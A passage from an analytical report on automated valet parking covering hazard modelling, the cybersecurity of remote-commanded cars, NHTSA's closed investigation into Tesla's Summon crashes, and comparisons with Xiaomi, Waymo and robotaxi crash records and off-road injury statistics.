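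One hazard analysis method starts by listing what the car must be able to do, such as detecting an obstacle, and the conditions on which each ability depends. A fault tree then traces a hazard back to its possible causes. For a hidden pedestrian, those include poor light and bad weather, which affect detection, and a slippery surface, which affects braking.

The researchers convert the tree into a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. They add estimates of how well the training data covers the relevant scenes, how uncertain the neural network is, and how thoroughly developers have tested it. To estimate the neural network's uncertainty, they run it repeatedly with some connections switched off at random. If the answers vary widely, the uncertainty is high.

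As a simplified, invented example, suppose a detector finds 99% of pedestrians in good light and 90% in poor light, and the sensors indicate an 80% chance that the light is poor. The expected detection rate is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 99%, or 91.8%. The actual method combines many more factors and also calculates the estimate's uncertainty. A car could use the estimate to decide whether to slow down or refuse a trip.

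The researchers connected the model to a simulated car with cameras and lidar and changed the weather while it drove. The system produced confidence values during the drive, which shows that the calculation can run alongside the driving software. But the paper reports no collision rate and doesn't compare the confidence values with how often the detector missed a pedestrian, so a score of 95% might correspond to 95% reliability or to 80%.

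Several of the inputs are also weak. Experts supply most of the initial probabilities, though data from simulation or use can refine them. Training data is scored by the share of samples that show relevant scenes, so a thousand nearly identical pictures of one child would score as well as a thousand varied ones.

The speed categories are too coarse for parking, because everything below 31 km/h counts as "low". The model therefore treats a car passing a pillar at 3 km/h the same as one passing it at 10 km/h, although the faster car needs more than three times the distance to stop. One printed set of limits, which software learned from simulations, also places a car travelling at 60 km/h in light rain both inside and outside its permitted conditions.

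The approach is still worth developing because a car could stay parked if a low score indicated that its detector had become unreliable. To justify relying on it, researchers would need to show in real garages that the score falls before detection gets worse.

### Why a car that moves by remote command is a target

The hazards discussed so far are accidents. An AVP car would also interest an attacker because it must be able to wake up on a remote request, start without a key physically present, and drive with nobody inside. VDA lists four threats to plan for.

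- Theft: a false command unlocks the car and switches it on, and the thief drives it away by hand.
- Unsafe movement: a false driving command sends the car into somebody.
- Loss of privacy: an intruder in the companies' servers obtains information about customers and their cars.
- Denial of service: an attacker overloads the system so that cars run badly or not at all.

The computer that guides a Type 2 garage can command every car moving in it, so an attacker who took control of it could affect many cars at once, whereas a stolen key opens only one.

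ISO addresses these risks for Type 3 systems in a technical specification, ISO/TS 23374-2 (2023). Its risk analysis rates threats to the link between the garage and the car, and to the link between the companies' servers, as "critical and major". The specification calls for especially strong protection of roadside equipment and servers in Type 2 operation. It leaves the specific methods for protecting equipment inside the car and the garage to other standards.

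### Certificates, keys and message checks

In VDA's design, the car and the garage must both prove their identity before the car accepts any driving commands. The car generates a secret key and stores it where no other device can read it. The carmaker signs a digital certificate for the matching public key, which lets others verify the car's identity without learning the secret key. The garage has its own certificate.

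When the car and garage connect, each checks the other's certificate. The car also checks that the garage's certificate has not been revoked, and it connects only to the network and server address that the carmaker supplied for that trip. The garage accepts only the certificate that the carmaker sent it for the same trip, so another genuine car cannot take the booked car's place. The car's security clock cannot run backwards, so an attacker cannot use it to make an expired certificate appear valid.

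Encryption protects the connection, while message checks help the car reject commands that an attacker has altered, or recorded and resent. This protection must continue inside the car, up to the steering and brakes. VDA requires a different set of keys for each car's internal messages, so that an attacker who extracts the keys from one car cannot use them on the rest of the fleet.

ISO's specification for Type 3 also requires certificates for local radio links, with a signature check as the minimum. It requires encryption for messages that manage bookings and handovers, but only recommends it for driving messages. The distinction is reasonable, because overhearing a steering command does little harm. Forging one could be very dangerous, so both kinds of message must be checked for alteration. For privacy, the example messages identify the car by a scrambled version of its vehicle identification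 number.

Certificates verify who sent a command but do not guarantee that the command is safe. An intruder who took control of the garage's computer could send commands with a valid certificate. The car would still enforce its 10 km/h limit, but a Type 2 car without obstacle sensors could not detect that it was driving towards a person. Independent sensors in the car would therefore improve security as well as safety.

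VDA asks companies to prepare for such failures. Carmakers and equipment suppliers must let each other inspect the relevant security plans and simulated attack results on request, and report breaches to each other without undue delay. Carmakers also need a process for delivering security updates promptly. These duties are important because a car may stay in use for 15 years, and no one can predict nearly that far ahead which software flaws will come to light.

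The customer's account also needs protection, because a thief who can pose as the owner can request the car even if the radio link is secure. *Secure Long-range Autonomous Valet Parking* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a booking system for cars that collect and drop off passengers away from the car park. Passengers identify themselves with a password, a smart card and a biometric such as a fingerprint. The passenger and the car then verify each other through the pick-up point and agree on a key for that session.

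Wang and colleagues support the design with a mathematical proof and simulations, but no trial with real customers. The three checks would make it harder to steal a car with a guessed password, but they also mean that a traveller who loses her card could be stranded.

Denial of service is the hardest of the four threats to remove, because neither certificates nor encryption can keep a radio link open. A Type 2 car stops when the link fails, which protects anyone in front of it but also lets an attacker stop the cars in a garage by blocking the signal, without breaking any encryption.

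## The crash record of Tesla's Summon features

Most of the public evidence on crashes by cars driving themselves through car parks with nobody inside concerns Tesla's Summon features in the US. The road-safety regulator, NHTSA, investigated the features for 15 months and closed the case in April 2026 without a recall.

### From 12 metres to 475

The first Summon, released in January 2016, moved a car straight forwards or backwards by up to 12 m and needed a valid key nearby, according to a Tesla owner's manual. Smart Summon, released in 2019, could also steer round corners to its user or to a pin on a map. Tesla replaced it in September 2024 with Actually Smart Summon, which can travel more than three times as far.

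| Feature | Released | Movement | User's maximum distance from the car | Longest trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summon | January 2016 | Straight line | Key must be nearby | 12 m |
| Smart Summon | September 2019 | Steers around obstacles | About 65 m | 145 m |
| Actually Smart Summon | September 2024 | Steers around obstacles | About 85 m | 475 m |

Both steering versions use the same button, which the user must hold down to keep the car moving. In the manual page for the 2019 version, Smart Summon, Tesla told users to keep their eyes on the car and said they did not need to look at the app. Actually Smart Summon added live video from the car's cameras, which gives users a second thing to watch.

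Tesla has also softened its wording on line of sight. Smart Summon users "must" keep a clear view of the car. In the current manual, Tesla lists a clear view among the conditions for starting a trip, but only recommends it while the car is moving.

If the car goes beyond the 85 m range from the phone, it slows to 5 km/h. It pauses beyond 100 m and ends the trip beyond 105 m. In Ireland, Tesla requires the phone to be within about 6 m of the car, the same distance as in UN Regulation 79. American crash figures are therefore weak evidence about the Irish version.

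Tesla makes the user responsible in all versions of Summon and warns of many weaknesses. Smart Summon did not recognise the direction of traffic and might not anticipate crossing vehicles. Actually Smart Summon cannot detect obstacles in the cameras' blind spots near the front wings, and can miss very narrow objects or things hanging from a ceiling, such as bicycles. Tesla also warns of a slight delay between the user releasing the button and the car stopping.

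### Early crashes and home-made tests

Owners began posting videos of Smart Summon within days of its release. Axios' *Tesla's mixed messages on "Smart Summon" confuse the public* (2019) cited reports of "chaos in parking lots" and suggested that either the technology was not ready or people were misusing it. Tesla's manual recommended the feature for retrieving a car "while carrying packages", even though the user had to hold down a button and watch the car the whole way.

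Avoiding busy car parks did not always prevent accidents. InsideEVs' *Tesla Smart Summon Demands You Be Precisely That* describes an owner whose car ran into the side of the garage when he tried the feature on his own driveway, as Tesla advised. The news site Electrek reported that another owner tested pedestrian detection on himself and the car almost drove over his feet.

Later complaints describe similar impacts. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Probing About 2.6M Tesla Vehicles Over Remote Driving Feature* (2025) mentions a 2023 crash in Houston in which a Model 3 struck a parked car that had a passenger inside. In September 2024, a Model Y in Henderson, Nevada, turned left abruptly and hit a parked vehicle. As the Houston case suggests, parked cars in the crash figures may have people in them or getting out.

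Early reviews of Actually Smart Summon were more favorable. *Tesla ‘Actually Smart Summon’ Real-World Test* (Dnistran, 2024) covers a video by a Tesla enthusiast and gives the verdict "80% magical, 20% awkward" in its headline. Videos like these can show that a failure is possible, but they are useless for estimating how often it happens because people choose which runs to post.

### NHTSA opens a case

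NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE24033, the first stage of a defect investigation, on 6 January 2025. It covered an estimated 2,585,000 cars with Tesla's Full Self-Driving package: the Model S and X from 2016 to 2025, the Model 3 from 2017 to 2025 and the Model Y from 2020 to 2025. Hetzner reported that NHTSA left out the Cybertruck pickup because it did not yet have Summon.

NHTSA's case began with 16 incidents, 12 of which were complaints about the older feature, Smart Summon. The other four were one owner's complaint and three media reports about Actually Smart Summon, and in all four the car had failed to detect a post or a parked vehicle. NHTSA considered the Smart Summon complaints relevant because those users also had little time to react.

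Ten days later NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions, *Information Request ID PE24033-01* (2025). The answers would have made an unusually good dataset. NHTSA asked how many sessions there had been each week since September 2024, how long they lasted, how far the cars travelled, and in how many sessions the car braked to avoid a collision. For each crash, it asked for the location, the user's distance from the car, the speed at impact and when the user released the button.

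The last two items could have settled much of the argument about supervision. If users typically released the button half a second before impact, they had noticed the danger too late. If they never released it, they had either not noticed the danger or expected the car to stop.

Tesla answered NHTSA's questions in three parts. In February, NHTSA gave Tesla more time for eight of the ten questions, according to the agency's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE24033-01* (2025). In March, it gave Tesla another month for a question about the company's own tests and analyses. Tesla argued that a full answer would take another eight weeks and that much of the material would concern work that never reached the released product. NHTSA recorded Tesla's request to narrow the question when it granted the extension.

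Tesla submitted the number and duration of sessions and the total distance covered with its first answers on 28 February 2025. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep these figures confidential "in perpetuity". It cited harm from competitors and "nefarious actors" who could use the figures to smear the brand. Tesla made the same request in March for its assessment of the alleged defect and in April for its testing methods and safeguards.

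Some of that material may well be commercially sensitive. The case for hiding the session count is weaker, because a competitor can't build a better parking system from knowing how often people use Tesla's, and the public needs that number to calculate a crash rate.

### What the investigation found

By the time NHTSA closed the case on 3 April 2026, it had counted 159 incidents, of which 97 were crashes. It had no reports of injuries, deaths, incidents involving pedestrians or cyclists, airbag deployments, or vehicles needing a tow.

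| Source of report | Incidents | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints to NHTSA | 17 | 15 |
| Tesla | 142 | 82 |
| Total, without duplicates | 159 | 97 |

Nearly nine in ten incidents came from Tesla's files. The 62 incidents without a crash may include near misses and app faults, because NHTSA's definition of the alleged defect covered lost or delayed connections.

NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2025) lists 13 complaints and its *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists 17, but only two complaints appear on both lists. The 159 incidents therefore do not include all of the original 16. NHTSA does not explain why it dropped the other 11 complaints. The most likely reason is that they concerned Smart Summon. If so, the closing figures cover only the 2024 feature, and there is no official crash count for the five years in which owners used its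 predecessor.

In a typical crash, the car bumped into a gate, a neighbouring car or a short bollard at low speed soon after the start of a trip. These crashes fit the weaknesses that Tesla lists in its manual, so this kind of crash was foreseeable. However, a warning about the car's blind spots is of limited use when the user can't see into them either.

NHTSA describes only three crashes individually. In two of them, the cars hit unoccupied vehicles in snowy car parks. The third involved a gate arm.

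Tesla sent its six over-the-air updates on these dates:

| Date in 2025 | Updates | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January | 2 | Detect blocked cameras better |
| 20 January | 1 | Miss fewer cameras blocked by snow or condensation |
| 30 January | 1 | The same |
| 6 February | 1 | React better to moving gates, using an occupancy network |
| 20 November | 1 | Add object detections from a separate neural network |

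Five of the six updates went out within about a month of the investigation's opening, before Tesla had answered any of NHTSA's questions. That is fast compared with a recall that sends cars to a workshop. Tesla had already promised in Chinese release notes from December 2024, reposted in *特斯拉汽车 2024.44.4.1 更新发布* (天天值得买, 2026), that Summon would abort more reliably when a camera was blocked. Four more updates on the same problem followed in January, which suggests that blocked cameras were harder to detect than Tesla had expected.

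It is unclear how well the updates worked. NHTSA asked Tesla how much it expected each change to reduce crashes and how much each one actually did, but published neither figure. It also did not publish the incident dates, so outsiders can't check whether crashes became rarer after February 2025.

### Questions that went unanswered

When NHTSA opened the case, it listed what it would evaluate. Its closing summary covers some of those matters only partly and omits others.

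| Matter to be examined | What NHTSA reported at closing |
|---|---|
| Top speed | Nothing |
| App delays and longer stopping distances | Nothing |
| Line of sight | Users lacked a complete view in the app; nothing on whether they could see the car directly |
| Restrictions on public roads | Only Tesla's description of where it intends people to use Summon |
| Use in unsuitable conditions | Two crashes in snow |

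A closing summary is only two pages long, so NHTSA may have examined all of these and left them out because they didn't change its decision, but the reader can't tell. The missing delay matters most, because users often have less than a second to prevent a collision. NHTSA opened the case partly because users said they had too little time to react, but it never published a finding on whether they were right.

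### What "a fraction of 1%" means

NHTSA's only statement about the crash rate is that "a fraction of 1%" of "millions" of sessions led to an incident. This is true but very imprecise. Since "millions" means at least two million, the 159 incidents amount to at most about 0.008% of sessions.

The phrase is easy to misread. *Tesla 'Actually Smart Summon' Crash Investigation Closed*, a CarComplaints article, reported that "only 1%" of sessions led to an incident. One per cent of two million sessions would be 20,000 incidents, about 126 times as many as NHTSA counted.

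The table shows how the reported rate depends on the number of sessions, which is an assumption in each row.

| Assumed sessions | One incident per | One crash per | Injuries per million sessions (95% upper bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 12,600 sessions | 20,600 sessions | 1.5 |
| 5 million | 31,400 sessions | 51,500 sessions | 0.6 |
| 10 million | 62,900 sessions | 103,000 sessions | 0.3 |

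The last column is needed because a record without injuries doesn't prove that the risk is zero. If the chance of an injury is *p* in every session, the chance of no injuries in *N* sessions is (1 − *p*)^*N*, or roughly e^(−*Np*), which falls to 5% when *Np* is about 3. With a risk higher than 3/*N*, there would have been more than a 95% chance of at least one injury, so statisticians use 3/*N* as the upper bound.

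With two million sessions, the upper bound is 1.5 injuries per million sessions. If Tesla owners used Summon ten million times a year, the record so far would be consistent with anywhere from zero to 15 injuries a year.

The bound also counts all sessions equally, although a car in an empty car park can't hurt anyone. If only one session in ten took the car near a pedestrian, two million sessions would include 200,000 encounters, and the upper bound would be 15 injuries per million encounters, or one in about 67,000. The rate per encounter is more relevant to pedestrians, but nobody outside Tesla can calculate it properly.

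It is unclear which sessions NHTSA counted. NHTSA used "Summon" to mean both Actually Smart Summon and Dumb Summon in its questions to Tesla, but only Actually Smart Summon in its closing summary. If its "millions" of sessions came from data for both features, and half of two million sessions were short straight moves with Dumb Summon, the crash rate for Actually Smart Summon could have been one in 10,300 sessions instead of one in 20,600.

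The session count and the incidents may also cover different periods, which would make the calculated crash rate too high. The session data Tesla supplied in February 2025 covered about six months, but the incidents may span all 19 months from the feature's release to the end of the case. If the session count was never updated and use was steady, the true rate of reported crashes would be about a third of the calculated rate.

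### Crashes that nobody reported

All these rates count only reported crashes. NHTSA says it analysed complaints made to it and to Tesla. An owner whose car has scraped a bollard has little reason to complain to either, particularly if she thinks she should have released the button sooner. A driver who returns to a dented door may not know that an empty car hit it.

Publicity may affect reporting. Four of the 17 complaints on the closing list have numbers within 450 of each other, while the whole list spans about 67,000. If NHTSA numbers complaints in the order it receives them, people filed those four within a short time, perhaps after reading about the investigation, and might not have complained otherwise.

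Nobody knows what share of Summon crashes goes unreported. If owners reported one in ten, there would have been 970 crashes, or one in about 2,060 sessions, assuming two million sessions in total. Tesla could estimate the share more precisely, because its cars record a good deal about each trip. NHTSA asked for information on crashes "detected by the subject vehicle" as well as those that customers alleged, but its summary mentions only complaint data.

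Under-reporting affects the injury record much less than the crash record. Someone with a broken leg is likely to see a doctor, an insurer and possibly a lawyer, each of whom makes the case more likely to be reported. The lack of reported injuries is therefore better evidence of safety than the low number of reported crashes. It is not reliable evidence about minor injuries such as a bruised shin, which a victim might well not report.

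Some reports may also overstate the car's fault. Complaints are allegations, and a user who activated Summon with a bollard in plain view might prefer to blame the car. This hardly affects a count of crashes, which includes collisions regardless of fault.

### The missing distances

A crash rate per session counts a three-metre move out of a garage the same as a 400 m drive across a shopping centre. Road-safety statistics usually use a rate per distance travelled instead. Tesla gave NHTSA the total distance, but neither has published it.

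The crash rate per kilometre depends on the average trip length, which is unknown. If the average was 50 m, two million sessions would total 100,000 km, with one reported crash every 1,030 km. At 20 m it would be one every 410 km, and at 150 m one every 3,100 km. The number of sessions is also a guess, so these figures show only how uncertain the rate is.

Distance would be an imperfect measure in any case. The crashes happened mostly at the start of a trip, so much of the risk comes from leaving the space. A car does this once per trip, however far it then drives, so a longer average trip would lower the crash rate per kilometre without making the feature safer. Ideally, Tesla would publish separate figures for crashes per exit from a space and crashes per kilometre of aisle.

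The record also omits collisions that a person or the car itself prevented. Summon would depend heavily on good supervision if users had to stop the car in one session out of fifty to avoid a collision, and mostly on its sensors if they almost never had to. No figure for these stops has been made public. NHTSA asked how often the car's own emergency braking had activated, but that figure has not been made public either.

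### Why Tesla filed no Summon crash reports

Since 2021, a federal order, Standing General Order 2021-01, has required companies to tell NHTSA about certain crashes involving automated driving or Level 2 driver assistance. When NHTSA opened the Summon case, it noted that Tesla had reported no Summon crashes under the order. The lack of reports has an innocent explanation, although Hetzner called it an "alleged compliance failure".

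For Level 2 systems, the order applies only if the system was active in the 30 seconds before the crash and the outcome was serious enough. Qualifying outcomes include a death, a person being taken to hospital, or the involvement of a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements for automated driving*. A scraped bumper does not qualify, and none of the 97 crashes in the closing summary seems to have had a qualifying outcome.

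The order also applies only to publicly accessible roads, while Tesla intends Summon for private car parks and driveways. Whether the aisle of a supermarket car park is such a road could be disputed, but minor crashes fall below the threshold either way.

Tesla's classification of Summon as Level 2 affects which crashes enter the record, because makers of fully automated systems have to report much lighter crashes. If Tesla had classified Summon as Level 4, a crumpled door could have been enough to require a report when the empty car hit a parked one.

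NHTSA relaxed the order in 2025. NHTSA issued the third amendment on 24 April, and it took effect on 16 June. The law firm Sidley, in *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, says that the basic structure stayed the same but that several duties became significantly lighter:

- Companies have five days to file a report where they previously had one, according to Mondaq's *DOT and NHTSA announce autonomous vehicle framework*.
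- If one company has reported a crash, others involved no longer have to report it too, according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025).
- Crashes of automated vehicles that cause less than $1,000 of damage need no report, according to the repair-trade association ASA.

The public loses little from the longer deadline and the end of duplicate reports. The $1,000 threshold excludes some of the bollard and gate impacts typical of parking, so future data on Level 4 valet parking may also omit minor crashes. The order was due to expire in April 2026, and NHTSA planned to replace it with a permanent rule. It is unclear whether the rule came in time.

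In 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into why Tesla had apparently not been reporting crashes promptly, according to *Top auto regulator opens special probe after a Tesla slams into a Texas home* (Condon, 2026). The investigation concerns late reports of crashes that the order does cover, so it is not evidence that Tesla hid Summon crashes, but it is a reason to prefer data that someone other than the manufacturer can check.

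### What closing the case decided

NHTSA closed the case without finding that Summon is free of defects, and it can act again if circumstances change.

NHTSA has limited staff and uses a preliminary evaluation to help decide whether a problem deserves more of their time. Electrek's *NHTSA closes Tesla Smart Summon probe after 159 incidents* contrasts this case, which involved dented cars and no injuries, with another Tesla investigation that involves a death. Investigators' time is better spent on more serious cases, so closing the probe was reasonable, but the closure does not certify that the feature is safe.

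NHTSA's summary describes what Tesla intended each of the six updates to improve, and NHTSA closed the case because of the low number and severity of incidents. Electrek reports that NHTSA found the updates had "adequately addressed the issues", but the summary contains no such finding.

### Since April 2026

NHTSA does not appear to have opened another Summon investigation since then, but Tesla has changed the feature in ways that make the old record less relevant.

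The most important change came in May 2026, when Tesla raised the speed limit from 6 to 8 mph on newer cars. A car at 8 mph has 78% more kinetic energy than one at 6 mph and leaves its user less time to react. The record of 97 crashes and no injuries comes from the slower version, and it is unknown whether the record would have been the same at 8 mph. Top speed was one of the questions NHTSA had set out to examine.

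Tesla then brought Summon to the Cybertruck, as Tesla North's *Cybertruck Is Getting Actually Smart Summon. Tesla Makes It Official* (2026) reported in June. The first release went only to a small group of early-access owners, according to Tesla Oracle's *FSD v14.3.4 (2026.14.6.10)*. The investigation did not include the Cybertruck, so the crash record does not cover it. Tesla seems to have kept the truck at the lower speed, judging by owners' videos described in Tesla Oracle's *Watch the Cybertruck Summon feature in action*.

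One of those videos is encouraging because the truck abandoned the trip when low sun was shining into its cameras. The cars in the two snow crashes should have abandoned their trips too. But the video shows only one session, and a stranded truck can also be a nuisance, because Summon cannot yet pull over when it gets stuck.

Other owners filmed themselves operating Summon while standing on the truck's open load bed. They could see well and stayed close to the vehicle, but Tesla designed the feature for people standing outside it. Tesla warns that the car may stop suddenly if it aborts a trip, and someone holding a phone in one hand could then easily fall. A hazard analysis for an empty vehicle might not have included that injury, and no amount of testing with empty cars would have revealed it.

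## The record of other systems and the comparison with human drivers

A count of 97 crashes is hard to judge without a comparison. Valet-parking systems, robotaxis and ordinary drivers all move cars slowly past gates, posts and pedestrians, but companies and agencies count the resulting collisions in very different ways.

### Valet parking: no figures to go on

Operator-run valet parking should be the closest comparison, because the car is empty and stays in a car park. But no public figures have been found for trips, emergency stops or collisions at Stuttgart Airport. Mercedes-Benz and Bosch gave no operating data when they announced the approval, even for their earlier museum service. It is unclear what operators in Asia have published.

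The lack of reported collisions is not evidence of safety, because a service that makes few drives would have few collisions even if it were unsafe. After the approval, APCOA and Bosch planned to equip 15 more German garages, starting work in 2023 with up to four spaces in each, or at most 60 in total. If one car drove into and out of each space every day, there would be about 43,800 drives a year.

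Even if all 15 garages had gone a full year without a collision, this would not have shown that valet parking crashes less often than Summon's reported rate. That rate was one crash in 20,600 sessions, assuming two million sessions in total. By the 3/*N* rule used for Summon's injury record, the true rate for valet parking could still have been as high as one collision in 14,600 drives.

Emergency stops would be more informative than collisions because they probably happen far more often. An operator could learn from a few months of stops whether its cars were braking for people, shadows or a weak radio signal.

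### Xiaomi's bad night

On 30 October 2024 the Chinese phone and car maker Xiaomi released an over-the-air update that added automatic parking to the standard version of its SU7 electric car. Two weeks later, SU7s began hitting things while parking themselves. Xiao (2024), in *Xiaomi SU7 Owners Report Parking System Bug*, reports that the collisions happened between the evening of 14 November and the early hours of the next day, while Wang (2024), in *Xiaomi's ceiling-level automatic parking has also crashed*, reports that they started at noon. According to Wang, more than 70 owners had registered accidents by 26 November, and in severe cases the impact knocked off the rear bumper.

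Xiaomi recalled 30,931 cars on 24 January 2025. According to the Chinese market regulator's notice, as reported by Monika in *Xiaomi EV recalls over 30,000 SU7 EVs via OTA update*, the cause was a software flaw that could produce timing errors and make the parking system less able to detect static obstacles. Gizmochina reports that Xiaomi traced the fault to the cloud service that supports automated parking. The company corrected the service and added safeguards to the parking system.

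Neither account explains how a timing error could hide a wall. One plausible explanation is that the software treated old sensor readings as current. A car reversing at 3 km/h covers 42 cm in half a second, so a reading that old would place the wall 42 cm too far away.

Xiaomi acknowledged 255 complaints (McDee, 2025, *Xiaomi announces first SU7 recall over parking assist glitch*), or about one for every 120 recalled cars, though some may not involve a collision. A crash rate cannot be calculated because the number of times the cars parked themselves that night is unknown. Makers' usage totals would need careful interpretation in any case. Huawei, for example, held a contest for the most parking sessions.

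Most of the accidents seem to have had one cause, which matters for every other record in this field because the 3/*N* rule assumes that sessions are independent. A fault in a shared cloud service affects thousands of cars at once, so a fleet can park safely for months and then fail in many places on the same night. An official test of a single car would probably have missed the fault unless it took place on the day the fault occurred. Building-guided garages have a similar weakness, because one computer guides every car.

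The feature was parking assistance, so a driver should have been supervising each car, but dozens of cars still hit something.

Xiaomi recalled far more SU7s, 116,887, in September 2025. According to Yicai's *Xiaomi Auto to Recall Third of Delivered SU7 Amid ADAS Safety Risks*, that recall concerned navigation-assisted driving on the road, so it should not count against the parking system.

### Waymo's gates and chains

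Robotaxis are Level 4 taxis, often with no driver on board. They drive mostly on roads but also enter car parks to collect passengers.

Robotaxis from Waymo, which is owned by Alphabet, have had trouble with thin barriers, as Tesla's Summon has. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024 after 22 reports of Waymo cars behaving unexpectedly or possibly breaking traffic laws, and 17 of those reports involved collisions, according to Reuters' *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior*. The agency asked about seven collisions with chains or gates, and Waymo then told it about nine more. All 16 happened between December 2022 and December 2024, and none caused an injury.

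Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes these collisions to how the system detected the object or responded to it. In some cases, the system may have detected the chain and still driven into it. Waymo's cars carry lidar and radar as well as cameras, so these collisions support the earlier point that extra sensors do not solve the problem of chains and gate arms.

Waymo had finished the repair before the recall in May 2025. It released new software on 7 November 2024 and installed it across the fleet by 26 December. The company says the update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions but gives no figure.

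At least nine collisions occurred in the nine and a half months to 11 December 2024, or about one a month, but the report lists none in the next five months. If the rate had stayed the same, the chance of five months without a collision would have been roughly 1%. This is encouraging only if the list is complete up to May 2025, which the report does not confirm.

Counting recalls is a poor way to compare the safety of parking systems. Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles over 16 collisions without injuries, while NHTSA closed its Summon case without a recall after 97 crashes without injuries. Waymo owned every affected car and had already updated them all, so the recall was only paperwork to "fulfill relevant regulatory reporting obligations", as the company put it. Tesla changed Summon's software six times without a recall.

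### Who hits whom in a car park

A larger set of federal reports shows what happens when automated cars stop among human drivers. In the presentation *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, NHTSA researcher Espeland (2026) classifies 1,493 crashes between July 2021 and June 2025 in which a highly automated system had been driving within 30 seconds of the impact.

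One table covers 201 crashes in which a vehicle was reversing. In 95% of them, the other vehicle struck the automated one. A chart on the same slide covers 270 such crashes and shows a share of 90% for cars with no safety driver. The difference in totals is unexplained. In one example, a car reversed out of a parking space and into the side of a robotaxi that had stopped in a car park, with its hazard lights on, to pick up a passenger.

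This risk applies to any automated car that stops in an aisle. Stopping protects people in front of the car but leaves it where other drivers may reverse into it. A person at the wheel can sound the horn or back away. In mixed traffic, a valet-parking operator should expect some collisions that better sensors on its own cars would not prevent.

Crashes in which the automated car drove forwards into something were rarer. Of 106 such crashes with no safety driver on board, 88 involved stationary or miscellaneous objects, 15 involved a pedestrian or an animal, and three involved a parked vehicle. The objects included road debris, gate arms and, again, a chain across part of a car park.

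### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla has run a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, since the summer of 2025, at first with a safety monitor in each car. By February 2026 it had reported 14 crashes. In two of them the car backed into an object in a car park, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Fortune (2026) gives the speeds of these two crashes as 1 and 2 mph.

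Tesla's robotaxis have also hit chains. In September 2025, one turned into the entrance of an Austin car park and hit a metal chain at 6 mph. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes another doing the same in Dallas at 5 mph in May 2026. Two crashes are too few to measure anything, but the second shows that Tesla had not fully solved the problem eight months after the first.

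The total has since grown quickly. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts 43 robotaxi crashes in the federal data up to September 2026. Of these, 24 happened with no safety monitor on board, over nearly two million driverless miles. The Cybercab, a Tesla model built as a robotaxi, had eight reported crashes in its first two months of public service, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Four involved the driverless version. In one of the eight, another car hit the Cybercab in a parking lot.

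Five of the 43 crashes happened while a remote operator was driving. Electrek describes three: a car that mounted a kerb and hit a fence at 8 mph, one that hit a construction barricade at 9 mph, and one that hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. Like Summon users, these operators were responsible for a car they were not sitting in. They were trained staff who could steer, but they still hit obstacles at parking speed.

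Electrek also notes that every remote intervention in the crash reports ended in a collision, which is inevitable because the reports contain only crashes. Tesla does not disclose how often its operators take over, so a crash rate per intervention cannot be calculated from the five crashes.

Tesla withheld its descriptions of these crashes as confidential for a year, and it still withholds its data on Summon sessions on the same grounds. It released the descriptions in May 2026, and they mostly helped the company because other drivers had caused most of the crashes. The descriptions still need checking. In one report of a collision with an SUV in a car park, for example, Tesla wrote that its car "came to a stop", but in another field of the same form it recorded the car as backing.

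### Why a robotaxi is not a summoned car

Robotaxis and summoned cars hit similar things, but their crash counts measure different activities. A robotaxi usually stops in an aisle or at a kerb to let people in and out. A summoned car often starts in a tight space between two parked cars, where most of Summon's reported crashes occurred. A robotaxi has no user holding a button, but it may carry passengers, who can open a door into traffic.

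The reporting rules differ too. Robotaxi companies report collisions at speeds as low as 0.4 mph, while minor Summon crashes are recorded only when someone files a complaint. A higher number of reported robotaxi crashes could therefore reflect better reporting.

Robotaxis are most useful here as evidence of which objects automated cars have trouble avoiding. Waymo and Tesla robotaxis use different sensors and software, and neither relies on a phone user to watch for obstacles, yet both have driven into chains. This suggests that the difficulty with thin barriers is technical, and that more attentive Summon users would only partly make up for it.

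### Deaths and injuries off the road

Ordinary crash statistics cover public roads, so they leave out most incidents in car parks and driveways. Congress told NHTSA to start counting those incidents in 2007. Advocates still consider the victims neglected. "It shouldn't matter where you're run over and killed", Amber Rollins of the group Kids and Car Safety told Streetsblog USA (2024).

NHTSA's *Non-Traffic Surveillance* (2024) estimates that crashes off public roads killed 3,990 people in the US in 2021 and injured 64,838. Crashes on public roads killed 43,230 people that year, about eleven times as many, according to IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024*.

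Most of the 3,990 are of little use for assessing parking, because nearly three quarters were vehicle occupants, almost all in single-vehicle crashes, and the data include private roads as well as car parks. The relevant group is people outside the vehicle. The table shows the annual averages for 2017 to 2021.

| What hit the person | Killed per year | Injured per year | Injured for each death |
|---|---|---|---|
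| Vehicle moving forwards | 447 | 12,574 | 28 |
| Vehicle reversing | 263 | 10,076 | 38 |
| Vehicle rolling away with no driver in control | 163 | 1,545 | 9 |

Among accidents involving human-driven cars, rollaways are the closest equivalent to an empty car that has lost control. They injure relatively few people, but a much larger share of the victims die. NHTSA does not explain why, but a car rolling down a slope gains speed with nobody braking, and some victims may have been trying to stop it. The figures support the rule that a parked valet car must hold itself on a slope without power.

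These estimates are based on few records. For people killed outside a vehicle in 2021, NHTSA multiplied each recorded death by 12.34 to account for deaths missing from its files. The 234 deaths it attributes to reversing vehicles that year therefore correspond to about 19 records. With so few records, chance alone could easily move the estimate by 40% in either direction. The apparent fall from 327 deaths in 2017 to 192 in 2018 may be due to chance.

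Young children and older adults face the greatest risk from reversing vehicles. In 2007, reversing vehicles killed nearly 100 children and injured 2,000, most often in residential driveways, according to Automotive Fleet's *NHTSA Report* (2009).

### Have rear cameras helped?

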